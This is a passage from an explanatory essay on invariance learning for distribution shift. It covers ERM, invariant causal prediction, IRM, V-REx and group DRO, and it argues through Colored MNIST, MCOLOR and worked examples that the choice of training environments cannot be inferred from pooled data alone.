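# Choosing training environments for invariance learning when the causal structure of the data is unknown

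## Learning from several data sources: the basic idea

Invariance learning is a branch of machine learning for training data that come from several sources, such as several hospitals, websites or years. An ordinary predictor uses any pattern that improves its predictions on the training examples. An invariance method keeps only the patterns that hold in every source, on the reasoning that a pattern that changes between known sources will probably change again in a new one. Researchers call each source an *environment* and treat its examples as draws from one distribution. The quantity to predict is the *label*, written Y, and the inputs are written X.

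### When a useful cue stops working

Most photographs of cows also show grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three cow pictures through a commercial image tagger. It tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach picture, the top five tags included water and seashore but no animal, and for another the closest tag was "mammal". Three pictures are weak evidence, so the researchers also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new animal images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine other locations. Both sets of locations were in the same region and had the same species in similar proportions, so the change of scene is the most likely cause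 of the higher error rate.

Much larger training sets had not removed the problem by early 2025. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 real images that each contain a different misleading cue, such as ski poles held by someone who is only walking. They tested 15 models that handle both pictures and text on multiple-choice questions about these images. The best models scored 37.9%, slightly worse than random guessing (40.7%), while the 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The scores on the misleading images are low partly because the researchers chose them from images that GPT-4o, one of the tested models, had got wrong, but the other models also did far worse on them than on the ordinary questions.

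Nothing has gone wrong with the training in these cases. The usual procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the predictor f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here ℓ measures how bad a single prediction is. If using grass as a cue lowers the average loss, ERM produces a predictor that uses it. This is the right outcome as long as future pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a bird detector. In forest photographs, a horizontal branch near the bottom edge suggests a perched bird, which helps when leaves hide most of the animal, but the same cue is useless indoors.

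This problem is called distribution shift. The distribution of inputs P(X) may change (*covariate shift*), as when a user uploads more beach scenes, or the relation P(Y|X) between input and label may change (*concept shift*). The two often occur together. No method can handle every shift. In Cho's argument for this, the label is binary, and in a second world the probability of each label, given the input, is one minus its old value. Everything a model learns in the first world then makes it worse in the second. Good *out-of-distribution accuracy*, meaning accuracy on data from a distribution not seen in training, therefore requires assuming that something stays fixed.

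Data from several environments gives some evidence about what that something is. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine cow pictures from two countries in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. Because both figures are high, grass looks like a good sign of a cow in the *pooled data* (the training data with the environment labels removed). The environment labels make it possible to see that the strength of this link differs between the countries. Standard practice throws this information away. For example, the creators of MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes, which hid which features of a digit are stable from one writer to the next.

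### Causal graphs

There is a causal reason to expect a cow's shape to stay informative when the grass does not, and causal graphs are the usual way to express such reasons. A causal graph has one point per variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The *parents* of a variable are its direct causes, and its *descendants* are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. Each variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of its parents and random noise.

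An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the rest unchanged. Cho illustrates this with a book on a desk. Pushing harder moves the book further, but picking the book up and placing it elsewhere has no effect on the push. An intervention can therefore show which variable causes the other, while the correlation between push and position cannot because it is symmetric.

Variables can also correlate when neither causes the other. One way is *confounding*, in which a third variable causes both. If a gene raised both the appetite for nicotine and the risk of lung cancer, smoking would correlate with cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. The other way is *selection*, in which the data include only cases selected according to a common effect of both variables. Suppose a college admits people who have either high grades or athletic talent. Among its students, grades and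 talent will tend to be negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated among applicants, because admission depends on both. Cho treats environments as a form of selection. Looking only at photographs from a forest selects on a common effect of the picture and the label, which can make branches correlate with birds.

*Conditional independence* connects graphs to data. Two variables are independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. Among people with the same version of the gene, the part of the smoking–cancer correlation due to the gene disappears. Selection instead creates a dependence between two variables by fixing their common effect.

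Arjovsky and colleagues have a small numerical example that is worth working through, because the whole subject is in it. One variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes another variable X₂:

- X₁ is random noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

In the first environment σ² is 10 and in the second it is 20. A linear regression of Y, run separately in each environment, gives these weights:

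| Inputs in the regression | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause, X₁, has the same weight in both environments. ERM on an equal pool of the two gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16, so it relies almost wholly on the effect. This rule is excellent by any measure available in training, with a mean squared error below 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for the rule that uses X₁ alone. But if an outside force in a new environment holds X₂ at 1,000 regardless of Y, the ERM rule predicts about 940 every time, while the X₁ rule is unaffected.

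### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this stability into a procedure for finding causes. They start from the fact that, in a causal graph, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on variables other than Y. The distribution may change if the list of causes is incomplete, since changes in a missing cause can still affect Y, or if the list replaces a direct cause with an indirect one.

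Peters and colleagues use this property in reverse, to infer causes from invariance. For every subset S of the input variables, they test whether the relation between S and Y is the same in all environments. The faster of their two versions fits one linear regression to the pooled data and checks the residuals, the differences between the true and predicted values. If the mean or variance of the residuals differs between environments by more than chance allows, they reject S. The output is the set of variables common to all the subsets that were not rejected. The test rejects the true set of parents with only a small probability α, which the analyst fixes in advance. When the true set is not rejected, it contains every variable in the output, so the chance of naming even one false cause is at most α.

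One of their examples comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in samples where experimenters had disabled another gene than in untouched samples. The empty set therefore fails the test, because something has to account for the difference. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so YPL273W by itself remains a candidate cause.

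The procedure is conservative, in that it tends to leave out true causes rather than name false ones. With a single environment, the empty set passes trivially, so the intersection is empty and the analyst learns nothing about causes. Adding environments can expand the set of identifiable causes but never shrink it. The analyst needs to know which examples come from the same environment, but not which variables the interventions affected.

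However, the method does not work for the problem of cows and grass. Thirty input variables already have more than a billion subsets, and a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels, none of which is a cause in the relevant sense. Arjovsky and colleagues also point out a subtler problem, which the X₁ example illustrates. The variance of the noise in Y doubles between the environments, so the residuals of the correct regression also differ, and a test that requires identical residuals rejects the true cause.

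### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, addresses both difficulties by learning the variables along with the predictor and by requiring a weaker form of invariance. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The same w must be optimal on top of Φ in every environment. For common loss functions, this means that the average of Y given the features must be the same across environments, though the noise around that average may differ.

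Written out, with Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The outer optimization searches for a representation and a classifier with low total loss. The inner optimization checks, for each environment, that no other classifier would do better there with the same features. A representation that includes grass fails this check because the best weight for grass differs between the 80% country and the 90% country.

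Solving this directly is impractical, since every candidate Φ would need a fresh round of training in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty. They also freeze the classifier at the number 1, which they can do because Φ is able to absorb any rescaling of w. The representation now outputs the prediction itself, and the practical version, IRMv1, reads

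$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term involves a number w that multiplies all predictions. If moving w slightly away from 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero, and the formula adds a penalty. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty, and at λ = 0 only ERM remains.

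In the X₁ example, we can compute all this by hand. For the ERM rule, the gradient is +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, so slightly smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. The two gradients cancel on the pooled data, which is why ERM stops at that rule, but the sum of their squares is positive. Only two linear rules have a zero gradient in both environments: X₁ with weight 1, and the useless rule that always predicts 0. The first term favors the X₁ rule because it has half the error of the other.

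In the example, invariance raises the training error from below 1 to 10 and 20, so λ has to be large enough for the penalty on non-invariant solutions to outweigh this increase. The penalty is also not convex, so the result can depend on where training starts. The proof that invariance in the training environments carries over to all others covers only linear models and requires enough training environments that differ sufficiently from one another.

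### Colored MNIST

The test that made IRM known uses an image set called Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the handwritten digits in three steps:

1. They gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. They flipped each label with probability 25%. A rule that looks only at the shape of the digit can therefore be right at most 75% of the time.
3. They coloured the images, red for label 1 and green for label 0, but reversed the colour for some of them: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second, and 90% in the test environment.

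The causal graph is the one from the X₁ example again, with shape as the cause of the label and colour as its effect. A rule that reads only the colour is right for 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments, 85% on average, and for 10% in the test environment. Shape is the weaker cue in training and the only one that lasts. The accuracies, in percent, came out as follows:

| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
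| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75 | 75 |

ERM performed as the arithmetic predicts. Its training accuracy is slightly above 85%, the highest expected accuracy for any rule on new images from the same two environments, so the network must also have memorized some of the label noise. IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was within about 6 points of that of a network trained without colour.

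This result may not hold outside the demonstration, because it depends on how λ and the other training settings are chosen. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, ran a comparison on Colored MNIST using Arjovsky and colleagues' settings, and they mark scores in it as the product of tuning on the test set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, held out each of the three environments in turn. When they chose the settings using only data from the training environments, ERM averaged 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. Those averages cover three different test environments, so they aren't comparable to the 66.9% in the table, but IRM no longer has an advantage over ERM. The original experiment shows that the penalty can remove a cue whose strength varies, but not that a practitioner without test data would know how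 strong to make the penalty.

### Other methods that use environments

Several alternatives to IRM start from the same kind of data. V-REx, the method of Krueger and colleagues, minimizes the sum of the environments' losses plus β times their variance:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{e} R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}\big)$$

Colored MNIST illustrates why this works. A colour rule misclassifies 20% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a shape rule misclassifies 25% in both, so a large enough penalty on unequal losses stops the predictor from using colour. The method works poorly when one environment has more noise than the others and no predictor can remove it, because the penalty then pushes the predictor to do badly in every environment.

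Two other methods align the features across environments without considering how they relate to the label. The first trains the model to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions, between environments. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that MMD is computed by mapping the examples into a special function space and comparing their means there. The second, CORAL, aligns the correlations among features. Sun and Saenko (2016) devised it in *Deep CORAL* to adapt a model to one new unlabelled source. Either method can discard a true cause of the label. In the X₁ example, the true cause has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a method that requires matching distributions would count it as unstable.

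Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss on the group of examples where the loss is currently highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on Waterbirds, a set of images they made by pasting water birds mostly onto water backgrounds and land birds mostly onto land backgrounds. A network trained with ERM classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall, but 60.0% in its worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, but only when they stopped training early, before the network had fitted every training example.

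Sagawa and colleagues formed those groups from the label and the background because they already knew that the background was the misleading cue. In Colored MNIST, the experimenters wrote the colouring rule themselves. Most people with a data set lack such knowledge. A hospital with ten years of records could divide them by year, ward, scanner or patient age, and every formula in this section could be applied to any of these divisions. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that a random division is useless, since both halves follow the same distribution, and that dividing by an arbitrary variable can destroy the relation one hoped to keep. All of these methods take the environments as given, which leaves open who should choose them and on what grounds.

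## How the split decides which correlations count as spurious

A division of the training data into environments is a *split*, and it determines which features an invariance method discards. A feature is *spurious relative to a split* if its relation to the label changes between the environments of that split. For a binary label and a feature Φ(X), this means that there is some value h, and some pair of environments e and e′, for which

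$$P(Y=1\mid \Phi(X)=h,\ \text{environment } e)\;\neq\;P(Y=1\mid \Phi(X)=h,\ \text{environment } e')$$

The same feature can meet this condition under one split and not under another, and adding a single environment can change whether it does. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) shows this in simulations with two features and 200 examples per environment. In one, the first feature alone and the two features together are both invariant across two environments, but after adding a third environment, only the first feature alone is invariant. In another, adding the third environment leaves only the pair invariant.

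Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. This ordinary use of the word does not refer to a split, but future data is unavailable at training time, so change across the split has to serve as a proxy for change over time.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a common cause, with no causal link between the two variables. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and recorded why their authors objected to the correlations they called spurious. Some gave more than one reason.

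| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It fails on new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It causes social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

"Spurious" can mean three different things. A correlation is *unstable* if it changes from one setting to another. It is *non-causal* if changing the feature would not change the label. It is *unwanted* if the people responsible for the predictor do not want it to use the correlation, whether because the correlation is irrelevant, harmful or inconsistent with human judgment.

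A spurious correlation is often non-causal, unstable and unwanted all at once. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints. The correlation is non-causal because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change whether a sentence is favourable. It is also unstable, since other reviewers may prefer sushi, and nobody wants a sentiment classifier to depend on it. Eisenstein uses the principle of sparse mechanism shift to explain why non-causal correlations tend to be unstable. Complex causal systems consist of separate parts, and a change of setting usually affects only a few of them. For example, a new setting is much more likely to change how often people praise pizza than what "delicious" means.

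This is only a tendency, though, and each pair of meanings can come apart.

A correlation can be stable without being causal. Bell and Wang point out that the tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, but the correlation is stable, and someone could use it to predict tides. A cause can also have an unstable correlation with its effect. In Eisenstein's model of reviews, a favourable review either praises the food ("was delicious") or denies a fault ("wasn't disappointing"). Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all reviews are favourable, and that one group of reviewers uses a negation in 10% of favourable reviews and 40% of unfavourable ones. A review with a negation from this group is then favourable with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. In a second group, which uses negation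 equally often in both kinds of review, the probability is 0.5. Removing the negation reverses the meaning in both groups, so negation is a cause of the label in both, but its correlation with the label depends on the reviewers' habits.

An unstable correlation is also not necessarily an unwanted one. The branch in the bird example is an unstable cue, but Cho proposes learning extra features specific to each environment so that a detector can still use it in forests. A stable correlation can also be unwanted. Comments that mention minority groups are more often toxic because these groups attract abuse. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as stable, but a filter that uses it penalizes people for naming their own group. They cite evidence that toxicity detectors often rate neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. If the correlation is the same on every website and in every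 year, no split by website or year will make it spurious, so an invariance method will keep it and removing it will require another method.

The last pair is non-causal and unwanted. A fever is an effect of an infection, not a cause, but doctors want a diagnosis to take it into account. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes the opposite case. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often just negated the first sentence, so "not" predicts the label "contradiction", and researchers commonly list it as a spurious feature. But without the "not" in "The differential will not grow", nobody could tell the right label.

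Joshi and colleagues separate such cases with two quantities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a good model must use it, but only together with the rest of the sentence. When Joshi and colleagues removed a necessary feature of this kind from a model's internal representation, performance fell significantly.

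An invariance method tests only whether correlations change between the environments it receives. It can help an analyst remove non-causal or unwanted correlations only if the analyst finds a split across which those correlations change.

### An invented example: two sites and two years

Suppose a company wants to filter toxic comments and has training data from two websites, A and B, over two years. The filter can use two features: whether a comment contains a grammar error, and whether it contains a certain insult. Each feature appears in the same number of comments in all four combinations of site and year. The table shows what share of the comments with each feature is toxic. All numbers are invented.

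| Comments with | Site A, year 1 | Site A, year 2 | Site B, year 1 | Site B, year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a grammar error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| the insult | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If the analyst treats each site as an environment, the toxic share given a grammar error is 0.9 on one site and 0.6 on the other, so the method discards grammar. The share given the insult averages (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8 on both sites, so the method keeps the insult. With years as environments, the result is the reverse. Two other splits complete the picture:

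| Split | Toxic share given a grammar error | Toxic share given the insult | Feature kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By site | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.8 | Insult |
| By year | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.9 and 0.7 | Grammar |
| By site and year | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7 | Neither |
| Random halves | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.8 and 0.8 | Both |

The same comments can therefore lead to any of the four results. More comments would not help with the random split. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that if the spurious features do not vary between environments, it can be impossible to identify the invariant part even with unlimited data. Conversely, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) shows that in some regression cases, environments that differ resolve an ambiguity that remains when all environments are alike.

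The result also depends on the mix of comments within each environment. The insult looks stable across sites only because each site has equal numbers of insulting comments from the first and second years. If 80% of the insulting comments on site A and 20% of those on site B came from the first year, the toxic shares would be 0.86 and 0.74. Splitting by site would then discard the insult as well, even though its use on each site in each year had not changed.

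The better split depends on where the company will use the filter. If it plans to open a third site, the difference between A and B is a reason to distrust grammar. Many people on B may write in a second language, which would make their errors weak evidence of toxicity. If the company keeps using the filter on the same two sites, the insult's fall from 0.9 to 0.7 is more worrying. Users may have started to use the word jokingly. The relation between grammar and toxicity should hold as long as the mix of the two sites stays the same. Bell and Wang criticize researchers for asking that correlations generalize without specifying to which distributions. An analyst who chooses a split is also choosing those distributions, perhaps without noticing.

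Most readers will probably think the insult is the right feature to keep because they know what insults are. If the two rows were called "feature 1" and "feature 2", they would have no reason to prefer either.

### Why the pooled data cannot settle the choice

It would be convenient if an algorithm could find the right split from the inputs and labels alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that this is impossible in general. They start with an example that has a binary label Y, two binary features X₁ and X₂, and two environments of equal size. There are two possible accounts of how the data arose:

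- In process 1, X₁ is a fair coin flip, and Y equals X₁ with probability 0.75 in both environments. X₂ is an effect of Y and equals it with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second.
- In process 2, X₂ is a fair coin flip, and Y equals X₂ with probability 0.85 in both environments. X₁ is an effect of Y and equals it with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second.

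The feature to keep is X₁ in process 1 and X₂ in process 2. The table shows the expected counts in a data set of 10,000 examples. For instance, in the first environment of process 1, both features equal the label in 5,000 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 3,000 examples.

| Features equal to Y | Process 1, first environment | Process 1, second environment | Process 2, first environment | Process 2, second environment | Pooled data, either process |
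| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 | 6,375 |
| Only X₁ | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 |
| Only X₂ | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Neither | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 | 375 |

The pooled data are identical under both processes, with shares of 0.6375, 0.1125, 0.2125 and 0.0375, because X₁ equals Y in 75% of cases on average, X₂ equals Y in 85%, and the two agreements are independent. The first share, for example, is 0.75 × 0.85. A larger sample would only give more precise estimates of the same four numbers. Any predictor learned from them will use X₁, X₂ or both, and will therefore rely on a spurious feature under at least one of the processes. Environment labels remove this problem. Under process 1, X₁ equals Y in 75% of cases in both environments, while X₂ equals Y in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other.

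The table can also be read as two ways of splitting a single data set, and even more extreme splits exist. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proves that, for a classifier that relies entirely on a binary spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance separates the examples where the feature agrees with the label from those where it does not. If we split the pooled data this way on X₂, then X₂ is right in 100% of one environment and 0% of the other, while X₁ is right in exactly 75% of both (6,375 of 8,500 and 1,125 of 1,500). If we split on X₁ instead, X₁ is right in 100% and 0%, and X₂ in exactly 85% of both. Each split looks like perfect evidence against the feature used to make it and in favour of the other.

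Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to other distributions. Let X_v be the invariant features and X_s the spurious ones. For any joint distribution of inputs and label pooled from several environments, with P(X_s, Y) not zero, there are alternative sets X_v′ and X_s′ such that

- X_v′ differs from X_v and contains at least part of X_s, and
- X_v′ and X_s′, together with some noise variables, generate the same joint distribution.

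The proof exchanges the roles of the features. With one feature of each kind, the rules of probability always allow the factorization

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y)=P(X_s)\;P(Y\mid X_s)\;P(X_v\mid Y, X_s)$$

We can generate the data by drawing X_s, then Y given X_s, then X_v given both. A standard technique for generating random numbers turns each step into an equation with its own independent noise, as a causal graph requires. In the resulting process, the formerly spurious feature causes the label. If there are several invariant features, Lin and colleagues exchange only one of them. Cho describes the simplest case, in which Bayes' rule lets us reverse the arrow between two variables without changing their joint distribution.

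The proof covers only the pooled distribution, but environments for the new process are easy to add. Unless Y and X_s completely determine X_v, the last factor can be written as an average of two different distributions, one for each environment.

The theorem allows the equations to take any form, so it may not apply when their form is restricted. According to *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026), researchers can identify a causal graph from purely observational data if they assume, for example, that each variable is a function of its causes plus a separate noise term. The recipe with the roles exchanged may then break this assumption, which would rule it out. But the assumption has to come from knowledge outside the pooled data. The paper also shows that, with two auxiliary environments, researchers can replace it with the much weaker assumption that the equations are invertible.

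### Reversing the roles of shape and colour

Colored MNIST follows process 1, with shape as X₁ and colour as X₂, so Lin and colleagues built a second image set, MCOLOR, that follows process 2. In MCOLOR, the label follows the colour 85% of the time in every environment. The digit's shape agrees with the label 80% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% in the test environment. A good predictor for MCOLOR should therefore use the colour and ignore the shape.

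They compared four training methods on both sets. Only IRM received the true environment labels. EIIL, the method of *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, first trains an ordinary model and then looks for the split on which that model violates invariance the most. Learning from failures (LfF) gives more weight to examples that a simple model gets wrong. The last row shows ERM trained on the invariant feature alone. The figures are accuracies in percent:

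| Method | Colored MNIST, training | MCOLOR, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 86.4 | 86.3 | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 76.7 | 76.6 | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 72.5 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with true environments | 71.4 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature | 75.2 | 85.0 | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL, which uses no environment labels, matched IRM on Colored MNIST but scored 17.8% on MCOLOR, against IRM's 84.7%. The training accuracies help to explain this. EIIL, ERM and LfF, the three methods without environment labels, each have almost the same training accuracy on both sets, as expected, because the pooled data have the same distribution. In effect, each method learned one predictor, which Lin and colleagues then evaluated on two different tests. Colour is the stronger cue in both sets, so the ordinary model in EIIL's first stage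 relies mainly on colour, and the second stage produces a split that makes colour look unstable. Treating colour as unstable is correct for Colored MNIST but not for MCOLOR. ERM and LfF fail on Colored MNIST instead. Only IRM's training accuracy differs much between the two sets, because only IRM received information that differed between them.

MCOLOR is an artificial data set built to make this point, so the experiment doesn't measure how often EIIL fails on real data. But it shows that a good score on Colored MNIST is weak evidence that a method can find environments, because a method that always discards the stronger cue would also score well.

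### The same ambiguity in graph data

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in graphs, which consist of points and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The aim is to find the part of the graph whose relation to the label is invariant. In their simplest model, each graph has two parts. The first fails to match the label with probability α, which is the same in every environment, and the second with probability β, which varies between environments.

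Let α be 0.2, and let β be 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in another. In an equal pool of the two, both pieces have an error rate of 0.2, so swapping them leaves the pooled data unchanged. A second pair of environments, in which the first piece varies and the second is constant, therefore gives the same pooled data. Any algorithm that sees only this data and works on one pair must fail on the other. This case is slightly stronger than Lin and colleagues' example, where the two features differ in strength, so a rule such as "keep the weaker cue" would at least give a definite answer. No such rule applies to the pooled graphs, because the two pieces are equally strong.

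Some graph methods try to make up for missing environments by generating new ones from combined pieces of different graphs. Chen and colleagues show that this can make things worse. If the method mistakes the spurious piece of a graph for the invariant one, it labels each new graph according to the spurious piece. The invariant piece then matches the label only half the time, so the new data contain no trace of the invariant relation. In their experiments, two methods that infer environments for graphs did worse than ERM.

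Chen and colleagues propose to exclude the ambiguous cases with an extra assumption, *variation consistency*, under which the feature with the stronger relation to the label in one environment must have the stronger relation in all of them. This excludes their own example, in which an error rate of 0.2 lies between 0.1 and 0.3. It does not resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. X₂ is the stronger feature in both environments of process 1 (0.8 and 0.9 against 0.75) and in both environments of process 2 (0.85 against 0.8 and 0.7), so both processes satisfy the assumption, and their pooled data are still identical. One would also have to know whether to keep the stronger feature. The method that Chen and colleagues built on this assumption gets that knowledge from an auxiliary model, which the user has to choose so that it picks up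 the spurious feature.

### The argument step by step

The examples and the theorem support an argument with three premises:

1. An invariance method judges a feature by whether its relation to the label changes between the environments it receives.
2. Different splits of the same examples can give opposite judgments of the same feature.
3. The same pooled data can come from processes that differ in which feature is invariant.

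Therefore, no procedure can find the right split in every case from the pooled data alone. The choice has to rest on something else, such as a record of where the examples came from, an assumption about how they arose, or a decision about where the predictor will be used.

The penalties in IRM and V-REx satisfy the first premise by construction, although a neural network may also learn simple features more readily than complex ones, independently of the penalty. The comments example establishes the second premise, and the two processes establish the third.

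The weakest point is the phrase "in every case", because an algorithm could be nearly always right without contradicting an impossibility theorem of this kind. Methods that infer environments succeed when their built-in assumptions hold. EIIL assumes that the ordinary model in its first stage relies heavily on the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues mention other methods that assume spurious features vary more between clusters of the data than causal ones do. Such assumptions may often be reasonable. In photographs of objects, for example, shape is usually a safer guess than colour for the causal feature. But this guess is based on experience with photographs, and someone with an unfamiliar table of numbers has no equivalent experience. Lin and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state these assumptions openly. Eisenstein reaches a similar conclusion about language by a different argument,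 that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge.

### Do causes depend on the split?

One could object that if causes are fixed, it seems wrong to call a correlation spurious only relative to a split. Whether an insult makes a comment toxic depends on language and people, not on whether an analyst sorts the comments by year or by site.

The objection is right about causes, and Lin and colleagues would agree. They define the invariant features as the direct causes of Y, and in their example only one of the two processes actually took place. Their result concerns what an algorithm can find out. If process 1 is the true one, X₁ is a cause of Y under any split, but an invariance method will single it out only under some splits. If an analyst separates the examples where X₁ agrees with Y from those where it doesn't, the correlation between X₁ and Y will differ as much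 as possible between the two environments, and the method will discard the true cause. If the analyst splits the data randomly in half, the method will keep both X₁ and X₂.

Peters and colleagues' guarantee for invariant causal prediction has the same limit. It assumes that the environments differ through interventions on variables other than Y, which an arbitrary split does not ensure.

Some authors avoid the objection by redefining "causal". Cho describes a convention under which a correlation is causal if it holds in both training and test data, and spurious otherwise. Causes would then change with the choice of data, and the correlation between tides and moonlight would count as causal. The word is clearer if it is kept for what happens when somebody changes a variable. A stable correlation can still be valuable where causes are hard to name. For example, Arjovsky and colleagues cite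 the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature in every experiment but does not specify which of them is the cause.

Someone who can change the inputs and get new labels can test for causes without splitting the data. Joshi and colleagues did this on a small scale by having a language model replace words in a text and then collecting labels for the altered versions. An analyst with a fixed data set can't do this, and needs some reason to believe that the chosen split leaves intact the relation they want to learn.

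## Valid splits: which variables may define an environment

An invariance method discards every relation that changes between environments, so a split is *valid* only if the relation one wants to keep stays the same across them. In the example with two websites, insults may be more common on one site, but an insult must be equally good evidence of toxicity on both. A valid split can still be useless. If the data is split in half at random, every relation stays the same and the method has nothing to remove. An invalid split is worse, because it can make the method discard the right features.

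### Conditions on the splitting variable

For linear relations, Peters and colleagues write the requirement as an equation that must hold in every environment e:

$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma^*+\varepsilon^e$$

The intercept μ, the coefficients γ* and the distribution of the noise εᵉ are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the inputs with non-zero coefficients. The inputs may have any distribution in each environment. The direct causes of Y meet these requirements as long as nobody intervenes on Y. Interventions on other variables may fix their values, add noise to them, or change which of them influence each other.

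Most data sets do not come from interventions. For these, Peters and colleagues allow the analyst to split on any recorded variable U, or any function h(U), as long as U is not a descendant of Y. This works because, in a causal graph, Y is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. So if S* is the set of direct causes, Y has the same distribution given X_S* as given both X_S* and h(U).

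To find out what causes people to earn a bachelor's degree, Peters and colleagues used records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. They split the pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college, at the median of 10 miles. The distance comes before the degree, so it cannot be an effect of it. They also assume that distance has no direct influence on the outcome. One could dispute this, since pupils who live near a college can save money by staying at home. Of 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had a clear effect across all of these sets.

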